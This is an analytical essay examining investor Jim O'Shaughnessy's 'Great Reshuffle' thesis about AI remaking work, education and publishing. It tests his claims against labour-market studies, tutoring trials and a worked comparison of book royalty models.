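# Jim O'Shaughnessy's "Great Reshuffle": his thesis on how AI will remake society

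## What the Great Reshuffle is and how the thesis developed

The Great Reshuffle is Jim O'Shaughnessy's name for the present period, in which, he says, old models of work, institutions and media are collapsing and new ones are forming. O'Shaughnessy, an American investor, attributes this to the internet, the Covid-19 pandemic and artificial intelligence. He has explained the idea mostly on podcasts, his own and other people's, so there is no single definitive text, and his emphasis has changed over the years.

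He grew up in St. Paul, Minnesota, and became known as a quantitative investor, or "quant", someone who chooses shares by numerical rules instead of by the story behind a company. In Morningstar's *Investing Lessons From a Lifelong Learner*, he traces this approach to a family dinner when he was about 16. His father and an uncle were arguing about the head of IBM, and he asked whether it would be smarter to look at what a buyer pays for each dollar of earnings. His best-known book, *What Works on Wall Street*, applied that kind of question to about half a century of market data. He spent five and a half years at the investment bank Bear Stearns, as he told the money manager and broadcaster Barry Ritholtz in *Jim O'Shaughnessy on Infinite Wisdom* (2025), and left in 2007 to run O'Shaughnessy Asset Management as an independent firm. He put his son Patrick in charge in 2018 and sold the firm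 to the fund company Franklin Templeton in 2021. He now runs O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV), which backs start-ups and creative projects without outside investors' money, and hosts the podcast *Infinite Loops*.

### How the idea took shape

In an early 2024 interview with Ritholtz, *Jim O’Shaughnessy, O’Shaughnessy Ventures*, O'Shaughnessy recalled that the thesis began "around 2017, 2018", when he watched playbooks that had worked for decades stop working. The dated evidence begins in October 2019, when he told McCormack (2019), in *From Wall Street to Bitcoin*, that the media were still adjusting to the resizing the internet had put them through, the same idea applied to one industry. The podcast *Modern Wisdom* used "The Great Reshuffle" as the title of an episode with him on 27 May 2021. In a 2022 interview with the site Warp News, he still put the internet at the centre of the story.

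O'Shaughnessy turned the thesis into a business on 1 January 2023, when he launched O'Shaughnessy Ventures (OSV). Patrick interviewed him about his reasons in *O'Shaughnessy Ventures is Here* (2023), a special episode of *Infinite Loops*. The firm had spent three months in what its staff called stealth mode, though O'Shaughnessy had announced an investment in the AI company Stability AI in late September 2022, and a hurried web page drew nearly 1,000 subscribers within a day. In their launch statement, the staff gave three causes for the upheaval they called the Great Reshuffle. The pandemic had collapsed geographic boundaries, AI had changed what people are capable of, and independent media had weakened the gatekeepers, meaning the publishers, studios and newspapers that decide whose work reaches the public. The staff's wording, rather than O'Shaughnessy's own, is the tidiest statement of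 the thesis from that period.

O'Shaughnessy's first plan for what became OSV was a company called Gray Swan, which would have applied machine learning to investing. He dropped it because the computing would have cost too much. He had also agreed with Franklin Templeton not to manage outsiders' money again. He says he looked for industries that fascinated him and had the widest gap between old practice and new tools, but some of the alternatives were already closed to him.

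AI gradually became more prominent in O'Shaughnessy's account of the reshuffle. In October 2023 he discussed the thesis with Dave Nadig of the financial data firm VettaFi, in a conversation published as *Dave Nadig and Jim O’Shaughnessy Talk AI, Capitalism* (Neuwirth, 2023). Most of the conversation is about AI, but when Nadig asked for a definition, O'Shaughnessy began with the internet and went on to the pandemic. The show notes in Advisor Perspectives' *AI, capitalism, & the great reshuffle* (2023) likewise list the reshuffle, cultural lag and the pandemic in the opening minutes, and first mention AI by name at the ninth minute. By the time of an undated interview with the venture capital firm Primary, *Jim O’Shaugnessy on The Great Arbitrage*, generative AI came first. The phrase "AI-driven reshuffle" there is Primary's, but O'Shaughnessy's own answer also moves directly from collapsing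 playbooks to the falling cost of making and distributing content. He was still using the name "Great Reshuffle" in February 2025, when the libertarian magazine Reason gave it a segment of an interview.

The Great Reshuffle is distinct from two things with similar names. Nadig opened by asking about the "great reset", and O'Shaughnessy corrected him, agreeing that the Great Reset sounded a lot scarier. That was the World Economic Forum's 2020 programme for governments and companies to rebuild economies after the pandemic, whereas O'Shaughnessy is describing a process that nobody directs. *Reshuffle*, a book on AI and the knowledge economy by the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, is also a separate argument, although O'Shaughnessy has had Choudary on Infinite Loops to discuss it.

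### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from variance, a statistical measure of spread. O'Shaughnessy told Nadig that the internet was the "first universal variance amplifier in human history", meaning that it widens the range of what individuals can achieve, at both ends. The O'Shaughnessy Ventures staff page lists "Variance Amplifier" among his titles.

He puts no numbers on this, so the following illustration is not his. Suppose an outcome such as career success, measured on a suitable scale, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 68 percent of people then fall between −1 and 1, and 0.13 percent, roughly one in 740, fall above 3. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 and the mean stays the same, the share above 3 rises to 2.3 percent, or one in 44, about seventeen times as many. The share below −3 rises by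 the same amount, and the share between −1 and 1 falls to about 50 percent.

Because the mean has not moved, greater variance alone does not show that people are better off on average. If a given gain matters more to someone at the bottom than to someone at the top, greater variance leaves people worse off on average. O'Shaughnessy's optimistic conclusion requires either a rising mean or a curve that stretches further up than down. OSV's staff claimed both at the launch, when they wrote of "positive sum, asymmetric opportunities", but they called it a hunch. The case for asymmetry is decent in some fields. Someone who makes a podcast may lose only some evenings if nobody listens, and can build a career if it succeeds. The case is much weaker for someone who gives up a degree or a salary to try.

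The effect of more variance also depends on who bears it. An investor who backs a hundred start-ups can lose no more than he put in and needs only a few to do very well, so it benefits him almost by definition. A founder runs one start-up at a time and can't spread the risk this way.

O'Shaughnessy then argues that institutions suit the 68 percent of people near the middle of the bell curve and fail as more people move away from the middle. This is hard to reconcile with the playbooks he says are collapsing. An elite degree followed by a prestigious employer was a route for a small group whom universities and banks picked from the upper tail, not for the middle 68 percent. The 68 percent figure also applies to every normal distribution, so it isn't evidence of whom schools or newspapers were meant to serve. Even in the illustration, where the spread becomes 1.5 times as wide, the old middle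 band still holds half the population, so an institution that serves the middle would have fewer customers than before but still more than any other.

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that for most of history a genius could live and die unnoticed, because geography and a small circle of family, school and church limited people's lives. Now, he argued, moving one's "digital zip code" is far easier than moving house, and he can find and fund a genius in Bangladesh he would never have heard of before. OSV itself works this way, with staff in Singapore, India and Britain.

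Some of this is clearly right. A person with an internet connection can publish to the world from almost anywhere, which was not true in 1990. But somebody still has to find that person, and few people are looking for someone to fund. OSV, for example, awards 12 fellowships a year. Nadig also objected that some companies struggled with remote work and reportedly did well after calling people back. O'Shaughnessy conceded that what works for one type of company may harm another, and he had already limited his claim to knowledge workers. That is a large concession for a thesis about society, since the people he expects to do best in the coming decade include plumbers and massage therapists, who have to work in person.

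His investment advice also weakens his argument here. In Clearer Thinking's *Avoiding major investment mistakes* (2025), he said he would never bet against the United States because of its constitution, rule of law and protection of free speech, which he contrasted with prosecutions over Facebook posts in Britain. These advantages depend on where someone physically lives, which still determines which courts and speech laws apply to them, and usually which visa they hold, whatever their digital zip code.

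O'Shaughnessy thinks the internet seemed to change so little in its first twenty years because of cultural lag, the delay between a technology becoming available and people changing their habits to use it. People shopped and socialised online, he says, but went on working and learning much as before. The lag ended when "digital natives", who had grown up with the tools, began to reach working age and the pandemic then forced everyone else to use them. He reckons the pandemic brought working from home forward by as much as seven years. He also cites a friend at a large investment bank who told him that revenues rose by about 40 percent once bankers could meet clients by video. But mergers and share listings boomed in 2020 and 2021, so it is difficult to say how much of the increase came from video calls.

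His favourite example of the lag is his own company, Netfolio. In April 1999 he wrote an essay, *The Internet Contrarian*, predicting that 85 percent of internet companies would go under. He then started Netfolio, an online investment adviser that let customers exclude shares they disliked, such as tobacco companies, and replaced each with the next one that met the criteria. It failed to catch on. Some twenty years later his asset management firm built Canvas, a more powerful version of the same idea, which was what Franklin Templeton wanted to buy. He presented this to Nadig as cultural lag, but told Ritholtz that the technology "was not quite there" and that he had made a mistake in selling to the public, whereas Canvas went to financial advisers. Both accounts may be true, but if the technology was not ready and the customers were the wrong ones, Netfolio is rather weak evidence of cultural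 lag. Other cases of lag may turn out the same way on inspection.

O'Shaughnessy told Primary that generative AI lowers the cost of creating and distributing content, so one person can set up a business with tools that were recently unheard of. He has applied this argument to books and films in particular, and OSV has divisions for both.

The difficulty is with "distributing". Copying a file to a billion screens costs almost nothing, but getting anyone to look at it gets harder as the number of files grows. A guest on Infinite Loops told O'Shaughnessy that when everyone can make things fast, access to the publications that command attention becomes an even tighter bottleneck. He partly agrees. He expects a deluge of purely AI-made material, most of it bad, and OSV's staff wrote at the launch that filtering signal from noise would matter more than ever. They call the remedy curation, the selection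 of what deserves attention. But a curator whom many people trust is in much the same position as a gatekeeper, so cheap production might replace the old gatekeepers with new ones and leave most creators about where they were.

O'Shaughnessy concludes that the old playbooks fail and creators gain. He applies this even to manners, saying that audiences punish corporate and public-relations language much more harshly than they did ten years earlier. His claim that the old playbooks fail seems at odds with his view of markets. He constantly says that prices change by the second while human nature hardly changes over millennia, and he treats a strategy's bad years as something to sit through. He told Ritholtz that buying cheap "value" shares works, although it had not worked for a long time. If a decade of poor returns is only a phase for value investing, why would it mean collapse for the playbook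 of getting a good degree and a job at a bank? He might reasonably answer that the tools have changed for careers, while only the mood has changed for value investing, but this needs to be shown case by case.

### What would count against it

As O'Shaughnessy usually states it, the thesis is very hard to refute because it has no deadline or measured quantity. Fast change in an industry counts as the reshuffle, and slow change can be explained as cultural lag. He also says that nobody can predict ten years ahead, and on Clearer Thinking he said that "we can't know the future", though he was talking about stock markets. Yet he made a ten-year forecast himself when he told Nadig that people in physical trades would probably "have a great decade".

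He sometimes puts dates on his predictions. In October 2023 he thought that a competent AI agent on the phone, able to book a restaurant and choose a birthday present, would arrive "maybe this year". No such assistant was in general use by the end of 2023. This miss does the thesis little harm, but the date made the prediction much easier to judge.

O'Shaughnessy's own research offers a better standard of evidence than his interviews do. He told Ritholtz that when he tested investment rules for *What Works on Wall Street*, he used data that included companies that had gone bankrupt or disappeared in takeovers. Earlier academic studies had overstated returns because they looked too much at the survivors. His story about an Indian accountant with an OSV grant whose music video went viral has the same problem, because the accountant is a survivor. Finding out whether the internet has improved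 a musician's prospects would require counting everybody who uploaded a song. O'Shaughnessy is alert to this sort of problem in general, and he told Morningstar that he routinely asks language models for the strongest case against his own views. Those counterarguments are useful, but they don't replace data on the musicians who failed.

The thesis could be tested against several trends. If the internet amplifies variance, the gap between the top and the middle in earnings or audience should have widened most in the fields that went online first. If the old playbook is failing, the pay advantage of an elite degree and a prestigious first employer should be smaller for people starting out now than for those who started in 2005. Start-up funding and good jobs should be spreading beyond the few cities that have long had most of them, and creators should be keeping a larger share of what audiences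 spend, with less going to platforms and publishers. If most of these measures have stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against him. Wider gaps with no gain for the typical creator would support his account of the mechanism but weaken the case for his optimism.

Cultural lag could still excuse a bad result, but less easily than before, because the two events that O'Shaughnessy says ended the lag have both happened. The oldest of the digital natives he has in mind, born around 1997, are close to 30, and the pandemic began more than six years ago.

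## Work: who gains, who loses and what replaces the lost jobs

### The 2023 forecast

O'Shaughnessy made his clearest forecast about jobs in October 2023, in the conversation with Nadig that Neuwirth published. When Nadig asked who would win and who would lose, O'Shaughnessy said the winners would be "anyone operating in the real physical world", because AI could automate little of their work. He mentioned people with a plumbing business, licensed massage therapists and physical therapists, who he said could already take a job anywhere in the country and improve their pay and hours. The losers would be people doing repetitive work at the lower levels, such as junior bankers and junior associates. Nadig narrowed this to repetitive knowledge work and suggested adding "beginning actuaries", and O'Shaughnessy accepted both points.

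"The real physical world" is too broad a category. Driving is physical work, and O'Shaughnessy called Tesla's self-driving software amazing in *The Last Human Chief Of Staff (Ep. 300)*, a later episode of his podcast. The forecast makes more sense for jobs where every site is different, like repairing the pipes in an old house.

O'Shaughnessy's main example of what happens to the losers is the actuaries Nadig had brought up. He said AI would free them from copying and pasting. An actuary who could spend "say 40%" of the time on something other than grunt work would be able to think up new uses for actuarial tables and new models of risk. The 40 percent is a supposition, and the example assumes that the actuary still has a job. Suppose AI frees 40 percent of the week for each member of a team of ten. Six people can now do the old workload. The employer can keep all ten and get four people's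 worth of new ideas, or keep six and stop hiring for a few years. It will keep all ten only if it expects the new ideas to bring in more than the four salaries cost, which is hard to argue for beginners.

### Do better jobs follow?

The more general reassurance, that better jobs replace the lost ones, comes mostly from his staff. In *6 Life Lessons From Jim O'Shaughnessy*, an undated essay from O'Shaughnessy Ventures, a staff writer claims that inventions wipe out many jobs but almost always create vastly better ones, citing the Industrial Revolution as proof. Under "Jim's advice", the writer adds that AI will probably take our jobs within ten years and that we will produce better ones. O'Shaughnessy is much more cautious where the same passage quotes him. Asked how AI would affect entrepreneurs in ten years, he said he had "no idea". He shares the writer's general optimism, though, and has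 said elsewhere that he expects people's work to become more interesting.

The argument is that AI will destroy jobs and create better ones, because past technologies did so and AI is like them.

The first premise is right about the long-run average. Most people in rich countries have safer and better-paid work than their ancestors did in 1800. But the people who gained were often not the people who lost. British handloom weavers' pay collapsed as power looms spread, and they benefited little from the wealth that later reached their great-grandchildren.

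The comparison between AI and earlier technologies is much shakier. New jobs appeared in the past because machines made goods cheaper, customers spent the savings on other things, and producing those things still took human workers. AI will create jobs in the same way only if that last condition still holds. Sangeet Paul Choudary, who wrote *Reshuffle*, gives a reason to doubt it in The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy (Ep. 323)*, the record of his 2026 return to Infinite Loops. He says that earlier machines took over work that could be broken into fixed steps, but that AI can also do "tacit" work, such as market analysis, where people make up the steps as they go. If he's right, AI may take many of the new jobs as well as the old ones.

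The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more willing to rely on history. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argues that technologies such as electricity are a good guide to AI's effects unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument gives decent, though conditional, support for comparing AI with earlier technologies. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different and to require a lot of adaptation.

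O'Shaughnessy has compared AI to both electricity and agriculture. In episode 300 he expected that in 10 or 15 years people would stop noticing AI, as they have with electricity. With Choudary in 2026 he said, "don't think electricity, think agriculture". Agriculture is a less encouraging precedent. Farming eventually supported far more people than foraging, but skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them.

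Even if the likeness holds, the average reveals little about the people who lose their jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may need to move to new ones, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lower two-fifths of the wage scale, while roughly 60 percent of the growing employment is in the upper two-fifths. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are projections by a firm that sells advice on such changes, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, they show how the new jobs could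 be better on average and, for that reason, out of reach for many of the people who lost the old ones.

### Universal basic income

O'Shaughnessy came to accept part of this objection. In *Jim O'Shaughnessy*, an interview with the investor Eric Jorgenson, he said he had moved from opposing universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, to supporting experiments with it. The interview is undated, but it came after his forecast to Nadig because he talks about testing Grok, a chatbot released in November 2023.

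His reasons were that the change would affect all of society at once and that the adjustment would take longer than many people expect. He said some people would never manage it, "through no fault of their own", and that telling them to learn to code was bad social policy. He had also asked an AI model for the strongest case for basic income, and was struck by the idea that the policy's fiercest opponents are the people who run existing welfare programmes, because cash would take away their power over recipients. That may explain some of the opposition, but it is not evidence that basic income works.

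O'Shaughnessy expects most attempts to fail and says he would put his own money into trying different versions. He compares this to OSV's $100,000 fellowships, which he sees as tiny experiments. The comparison is poor because OSV selects fellows for their talent, and nobody would select the people he is worried about. A failed trial also does more harm when someone has come to depend on the money for rent.

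On Infinite Loops in September 2025 (episode 282), he called the evidence against basic income "fairly overwhelming" and admitted that it was painful for a quant to keep considering the idea anyway. He could defend it better than he does by pointing out that the trials show what people do with free cash when jobs are available, including whether they work less. If the jobs have gone, working less is a much weaker objection, and the trial results are weaker evidence about whether the policy would help.

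### Choudary's rival account

In the same episode, Choudary argued that looking at jobs one task at a time misses most of what AI will do. His analogy is the shipping container. Containers let cranes load ships, and dock workers predictably lost their jobs. But once ships, trains and trucks all used a standard container, shipping became reliable enough for manufacturers to buy components from all over the world and hold less stock. Middlemen who made a living holding that stock lost their jobs too, even though their tasks had not been automated.

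He expects AI to reorganise industries in a similar way, by letting firms coordinate without first agreeing on a standard. In construction, for example, architects, engineers and contractors use different software. AI can combine their designs, marked-up documents and plans into one view of the project, which changes which firm does what and who has power over whom.

Individual workers can then fall "below the algorithm", Choudary's phrase for interchangeable workers managed by software. His example is Uber. Finding the way used to be the skilled part of driving a taxi, but navigation apps made every newcomer roughly as good at it as a driver with 18 years' experience. Drivers still had work, but they lost their power over prices. The software took over the valuable part of their job and left them the drudgery, whereas in O'Shaughnessy's actuary example AI takes over the drudgery. Either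 could happen to office workers, so those whom AI "assists" rather than replaces could still end up worse off.

O'Shaughnessy largely agreed. He recalled a London taxi driver who had spent years memorising the city's streets and was furious that anyone could now navigate by phone. He worried about a "cognitive elite" getting further ahead of everyone else. He also said that junior roles were disappearing, along with apprenticeship and mentoring, because a banker can send work back to AI without getting complaints. This is bleaker than his 2023 forecast that juniors would lose only the dull part of their jobs.

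O'Shaughnessy and Choudary differ on remedies. Choudary thinks retraining is often a cop-out, since machines learn faster than people and nobody knows which skills will be worth learning. He knows content writers who have lost their work and have no way back to their old pay. He also rejects basic income because he thinks it compensates people for a broken system without giving them a way back into it. He would slow some automation, for instance by letting people keep a task until AI does it with 90 percent accuracy instead of 70. This would give people more time, but customers would pay more and someone would have to enforce it. O'Shaughnessy, who had complained earlier in the episode about European over-regulation, did not take up the proposal and went back to basic income.

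By his 2026 visit, Choudary was most worried about the young. Judgment comes from years of doing the work beside someone who already has it, which is a problem for the common prediction that AI will do the work and humans will supply the judgment. If firms find a trained AI easier to deal with than an untrained graduate, they have little reason to provide those years. Choudary admitted he had no very good advice for young people. O'Shaughnessy was more hopeful, and said the young would probably excel because they are native to the new environment. He cited the brilliance of teenage applicants to his fellowship, but the most gifted applicants for a $100,000 grant are very weak evidence about the typical graduate.

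### O'Shaughnessy's firm as a test case

O'Shaughnessy calls OSV an AI-first company, meaning that AI does whatever it can and people do the rest. In episode 300 he interviewed his chief of staff, Jean-Marc Daecius, who lacked the usual CV for the job but had won him over by promising to be his "last human chief of staff". Daecius said that when he was asked for a written proposal, he spent a weekend building working software with AI's help and brought that in on Monday instead. The staff now use the tool almost every day.

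Daecius's story is close to the best case for O'Shaughnessy's view of work. A capable person without the standard credentials got a good job, skipped the dull part and made something useful. But the promise to be the last human in the role had not yet been fulfilled. Daecius was still working through email and looking forward to a system that would know everything going on at the firm.

O'Shaughnessy also said that AI spares OSV from needing "100 people on staff". Nobody lost a job there, because the firm never hired those people. If many companies grow this way, the damage will come from jobs they never create rather than from layoffs, and it will fall mostly on people looking for a first job.

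OSV is also an unusual employer because it tries people out on three-to-six-month contracts before hiring them. O'Shaughnessy said he was worried about the 55-year-old who has done the same thing for 30 years, not about talented people. OSV's success is weak evidence of how that 55-year-old will fare, because the firm would probably not hire them.

### What the labour market shows

American figures for late 2026 seem to show a shortfall in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers attributed the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs, and named AI as a possible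 cause.

A gap from a trend doesn't show what caused it, and its size depends on the trend the researchers chose. AI alone is also unlikely to explain the early decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was only about five months old, too new to have changed hiring on that scale. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for much of that decline, though AI could well have become more important later.

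*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, gets closer to the people O'Shaughnessy had in mind. It compares new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. Among the most exposed, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Sorting people by major is useful because it includes graduates who never got the job they had trained for, whom a study of people already in an occupation would miss. But the exposed majors are likely to include those that lead to software jobs, and technology companies also cut hiring for reasons other than AI. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concluded that the new research on majors strengthens the evidence for AI's role but does not rule out the technology slump as a cause.

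The result supports O'Shaughnessy's prediction that beginners would lose, but counts against his hope that they would move into more creative work. So far, some of those pushed out of their intended field have taken worse-paid work instead. This covers only the start of their careers, and they may catch up.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found an effect on pay but none on employment. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to identify which of 321 occupations use AI heavily, then compared changes in pay and employment in those occupations and the rest from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that use AI heavily. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is about 6.7 percent of a $72,000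 salary, so the 6.7 percent seems to mean that pay itself ended up that much lower than it would otherwise have been.

This method controls for permanent differences between occupations and for shocks that affect all of them equally. It still assumes that pay in the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which is a strong assumption for a period that included a pandemic and a burst of inflation. The lack of an employment effect is compatible with the findings on graduates, since an occupation can keep its total headcount while hiring fewer beginners.

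If the wage effect is real, it looks more like Choudary's taxi example than O'Shaughnessy's actuary example, because people keep their jobs but earn less. The losses were largest among low-paid workers, at 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. O'Shaughnessy's junior bankers are not low-paid, so his list of losers may have left out many of the people most at risk.

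The evidence about the workers he expects to gain is weaker. The 4.4 million jobs added outside white-collar work are encouraging, and the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists September 2026 stories about an unusually good job market for Americans without degrees. But workers without degrees include cashiers and warehouse workers as well as plumbers, and exclude physical therapists, who need a doctorate to enter the profession in the United States. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the growth in better-paid jobs to be in healthcare and construction, which fits his forecast, but they also expect transport and logistics to decline, which conflicts with it.

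None of this shows that AI is helping the trades. If AI can't do a plumber's job, the plumber is safe from replacement, but pay rises only if customers want more plumbing or fewer people can supply it. Office workers who lose their jobs may put off bathroom renovations, and some may retrain as plumbers. Licences and long apprenticeships would slow that competition and protect plumbers' pay, but would also keep displaced office workers out of the work that O'Shaughnessy considers safest.

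## Schools, publishing and film

O'Shaughnessy thinks the institutions that select and certify people in education, publishing and film are losing much of their power, because anyone can now learn a subject, write a book or make a film cheaply.

Universities also show employers which applicants are worth interviewing, and publishers show readers which books are worth their time. AI makes teaching and production cheaper, but it helps far less with choosing applicants or books.

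### What he thinks is wrong with schools

O'Shaughnessy told Eric Jorgenson, in an interview titled *Jim O'Shaughnessy*, that schools teach students how not to learn. Students get good marks for repeating what the teacher said. He wants them to challenge what they hear and to "unlearn" a belief when the evidence contradicts it.

His evidence is mostly his own childhood. At his Catholic primary school he finished a reading programme in the third grade that was meant to last until the eighth. During the class's reading hour, the nuns made him sit at his desk with his hands in the shape of a Christmas tree. His father responded by handing him the first volume of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and he was hooked. One bad school in the 1960s is weak evidence about schools now. A house full of books and a father who took his side also helped him, and plenty of bored children don't have those.

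O'Shaughnessy prefers "proof of work", meaning things a person has already made and shown in public, to a CV. This is sensible, since a sample of someone's work is usually closer to the job than a degree is. But AI makes these samples weaker evidence of ability. A finished app used to show that its maker had skill and patience. If AI can build one over a weekend, the app shows much less, and employers may go back to relying on degrees. OSV can avoid this problem by trying people out for months, but an employer with 10,000 applicants can't.

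### AI tutors and the Malawi claim

In the 2023 conversation that Neuwirth published, O'Shaughnessy named tutoring and medicine as the two most promising uses of AI. He said that people have very different learning styles, and that an AI tutor can quickly rework a lesson to suit each pupil. However, psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to a learning style helps. A better reason to want such tutors is that pupils in the same class know different things, and a tutor can start from what each of them already knows.

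His example was Malawi, where he said Stability AI, the company he then chaired, had a remit to educate a third of the country's schoolchildren. He said the children with AI tutors were "way ahead" of those in traditional classrooms, but stressed that the results were early and that nobody had done a formal study.

He most likely meant the tablet programme that Malawi's government runs with the American charity Imagine Worldwide. Its software, made by the British charity onebillion, adapts to each child's progress, but it uses reading and arithmetic activities that people prepared in advance rather than generative AI. The software shared the Global Learning XPRIZE in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

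Researchers had also run formal trials of onebillion's lessons. Pitchford (2015), in *Development of Early Mathematical Skills With a Tablet Intervention*, randomly assigned 318 children at one Malawian primary school to maths on tablets, other activities on tablets, or ordinary teaching. After eight weeks, the second- and third-year pupils who used the maths software had improved more than both other groups. The trial found no clear effect among first-years. O'Shaughnessy therefore understated the evidence, but it supported well-made tablet lessons, not chatbots.

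Trials of generative AI tutors came later, and their results depend heavily on how the tutor works. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared a tutor with good classroom teaching in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. They learned more from the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and usually in less time. Even the lower figure is a very large effect, which would move an average student to about the 77th percentile. But the study covered only two lessons, with tests straight afterwards, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

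The World Bank's trial in Nigeria is closer to the setting O'Shaughnessy had in mind. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the additional hours and the teacher.

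Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found that a chatbot can also make pupils learn less. In their study of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary pupils, one group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot. These pupils solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam that they took on their own. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. These pupils did far better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

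O'Shaughnessy's own parenting fits this result fairly well. He told Jorgenson that when his children tried to use him as their "human Google", he pointed at the bookcase and told them to look it up. An ordinary chatbot gives the kind of quick answer his children wanted, but a good tutor sometimes has to make students find the answer themselves.

By late 2026, there was still little evidence on how AI affects learning. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reported that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

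Even an excellent AI tutor would replace only the teaching that schools do. Someone who has learned physics from an AI still has to prove to others that they know it, and supervised exams may become more important for this as homework becomes easier to fake.

### Infinite Books and the 70 percent royalty

O'Shaughnessy's complaints about publishing come from his experience as an author. In *The Publishing System is Broken (Ep. 295)*, a January 2026 episode of his podcast, he recalled that one publisher gave him a huge advance and then stopped marketing the book after two weeks. When Oprah Winfrey invited him onto her show, the publisher declined to print more copies because it had already made its money back, and Amazon sold out.

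Infinite Books, O'Shaughnessy's publishing company, is meant to do better than other publishers by using AI for routine work. AI corrects typos, lays out pages, flags contradictions between chapters and checks for plagiarism. He told Jorgenson that authors get proofs back the next day, or within a week if there are problems, compared with up to six months elsewhere. He says the company can pay authors more because it needs fewer staff. He told Ritholtz in 2024 that their share would always be above 50 percent and would usually be 70 percent.

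O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz in 2025 that his authors receive 70 percent "after the costs have been cleared", so they get a share of profit. A conventional royalty is a share of either the list price or the publisher's net receipts, which are what it gets from shops. The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract* puts ordinary rates for adult books at around 10 to 12 percent, but these can't be compared directly with O'Shaughnessy's 70 percent because the percentages apply to different sums.

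Take a $27.95 hardback, the price of one of the company's books. Suppose that shops pay the publisher half the list price, a rule of thumb that Forte Labs gives in its advice to authors. Suppose also that each copy costs $4 to print and ship, and that editing, design and marketing cost $30,000 in total. These cost figures are only illustrative. The author would then earn:

| Copies sold | 10% of list price | 10% of net receipts | 70% of profit |
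|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | $5,590 | $2,795 | $0 |
| 5,000 | $13,975 | $6,988 | $13,913 |
| 20,000 | $55,900 | $27,950 | $118,650 |

The profit share pays authors more than the list-price royalty once a book sells about 5,000 copies, and much more if it is a hit. Below about 3,000 copies it pays nothing, whereas a conventional author usually also gets an advance and keeps it even if the book flops. If AI halved the $30,000, the crossover would fall to about 2,500 copies, so O'Shaughnessy's mechanism could make a significant difference to authors. Ebooks and sales through the company's own website, where no shop takes half, should also favour his deal.

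Jimmy Soni, who runs Infinite Books, contrasted its 30 percent share with the 90 percent that Simon & Schuster "might take". The comparison is misleading because Simon & Schuster pays for printing and editing out of its 90 percent, while Infinite Books takes its 30 percent after those costs.

The definition of "costs" therefore matters more than the percentage. Writer Beware, a watchdog that warns authors about bad contracts, calls royalties on net profit the least favourable kind in *When Royalty Language in Publishing Contracts Isn’t What it Seems* (2024), because a publisher can manipulate the deductions. It says a 50/50 split may be worth considering, depending on which expenses the publisher deducts first. Infinite Books offers a better split, and there's no sign that it pads its costs. An author should still ask for a list of permitted deductions, and preferably a cap.

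It is also unclear how much of the 70 percent depends on AI. Authors Equity, another new publisher, splits all revenue with its authors in fixed shares. The Next Big Idea Club describes this as a way to avoid the usual advance and the long wait for royalties to exceed it. A publisher that pays no advance can afford to give the author a larger share, with or without AI, because the author carries more of the risk.

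Much of what Infinite Books does well seems to be slow human work. *White Mirror* is a story collection whose author at first wanted nobody to touch his text, then more or less rewrote the book with an editor. For *Dispatches from Grief*, a memoir, the team ran seven cover tests over about six months. Some of the promised technology has been late. In 2024 O'Shaughnessy described an AI agent that would notice a jump in sales in Omaha and contact local podcasters, and said such tools "work today". In January 2026 he was still using the Omaha example, and the dashboards that would show authors their sales were prototypes.

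By mid-2026 Infinite Books had five titles on sale. One was O'Shaughnessy's own book of quotations, *Two Thoughts*. Another was *Counting Thyme*, a children's novel that a large publisher first released in 2016. Two were memoirs, by Danielle Crittenden, an established journalist, and Jonathan Tepper, a Rhodes Scholar who had already written a book about capitalism. Only *White Mirror*, by the pseudonymous Tinkered Thinking, looks much like a book by someone the old gatekeepers would have missed. Five books are too few to judge a publisher by, but so far most of its writers already had a way into publishing.

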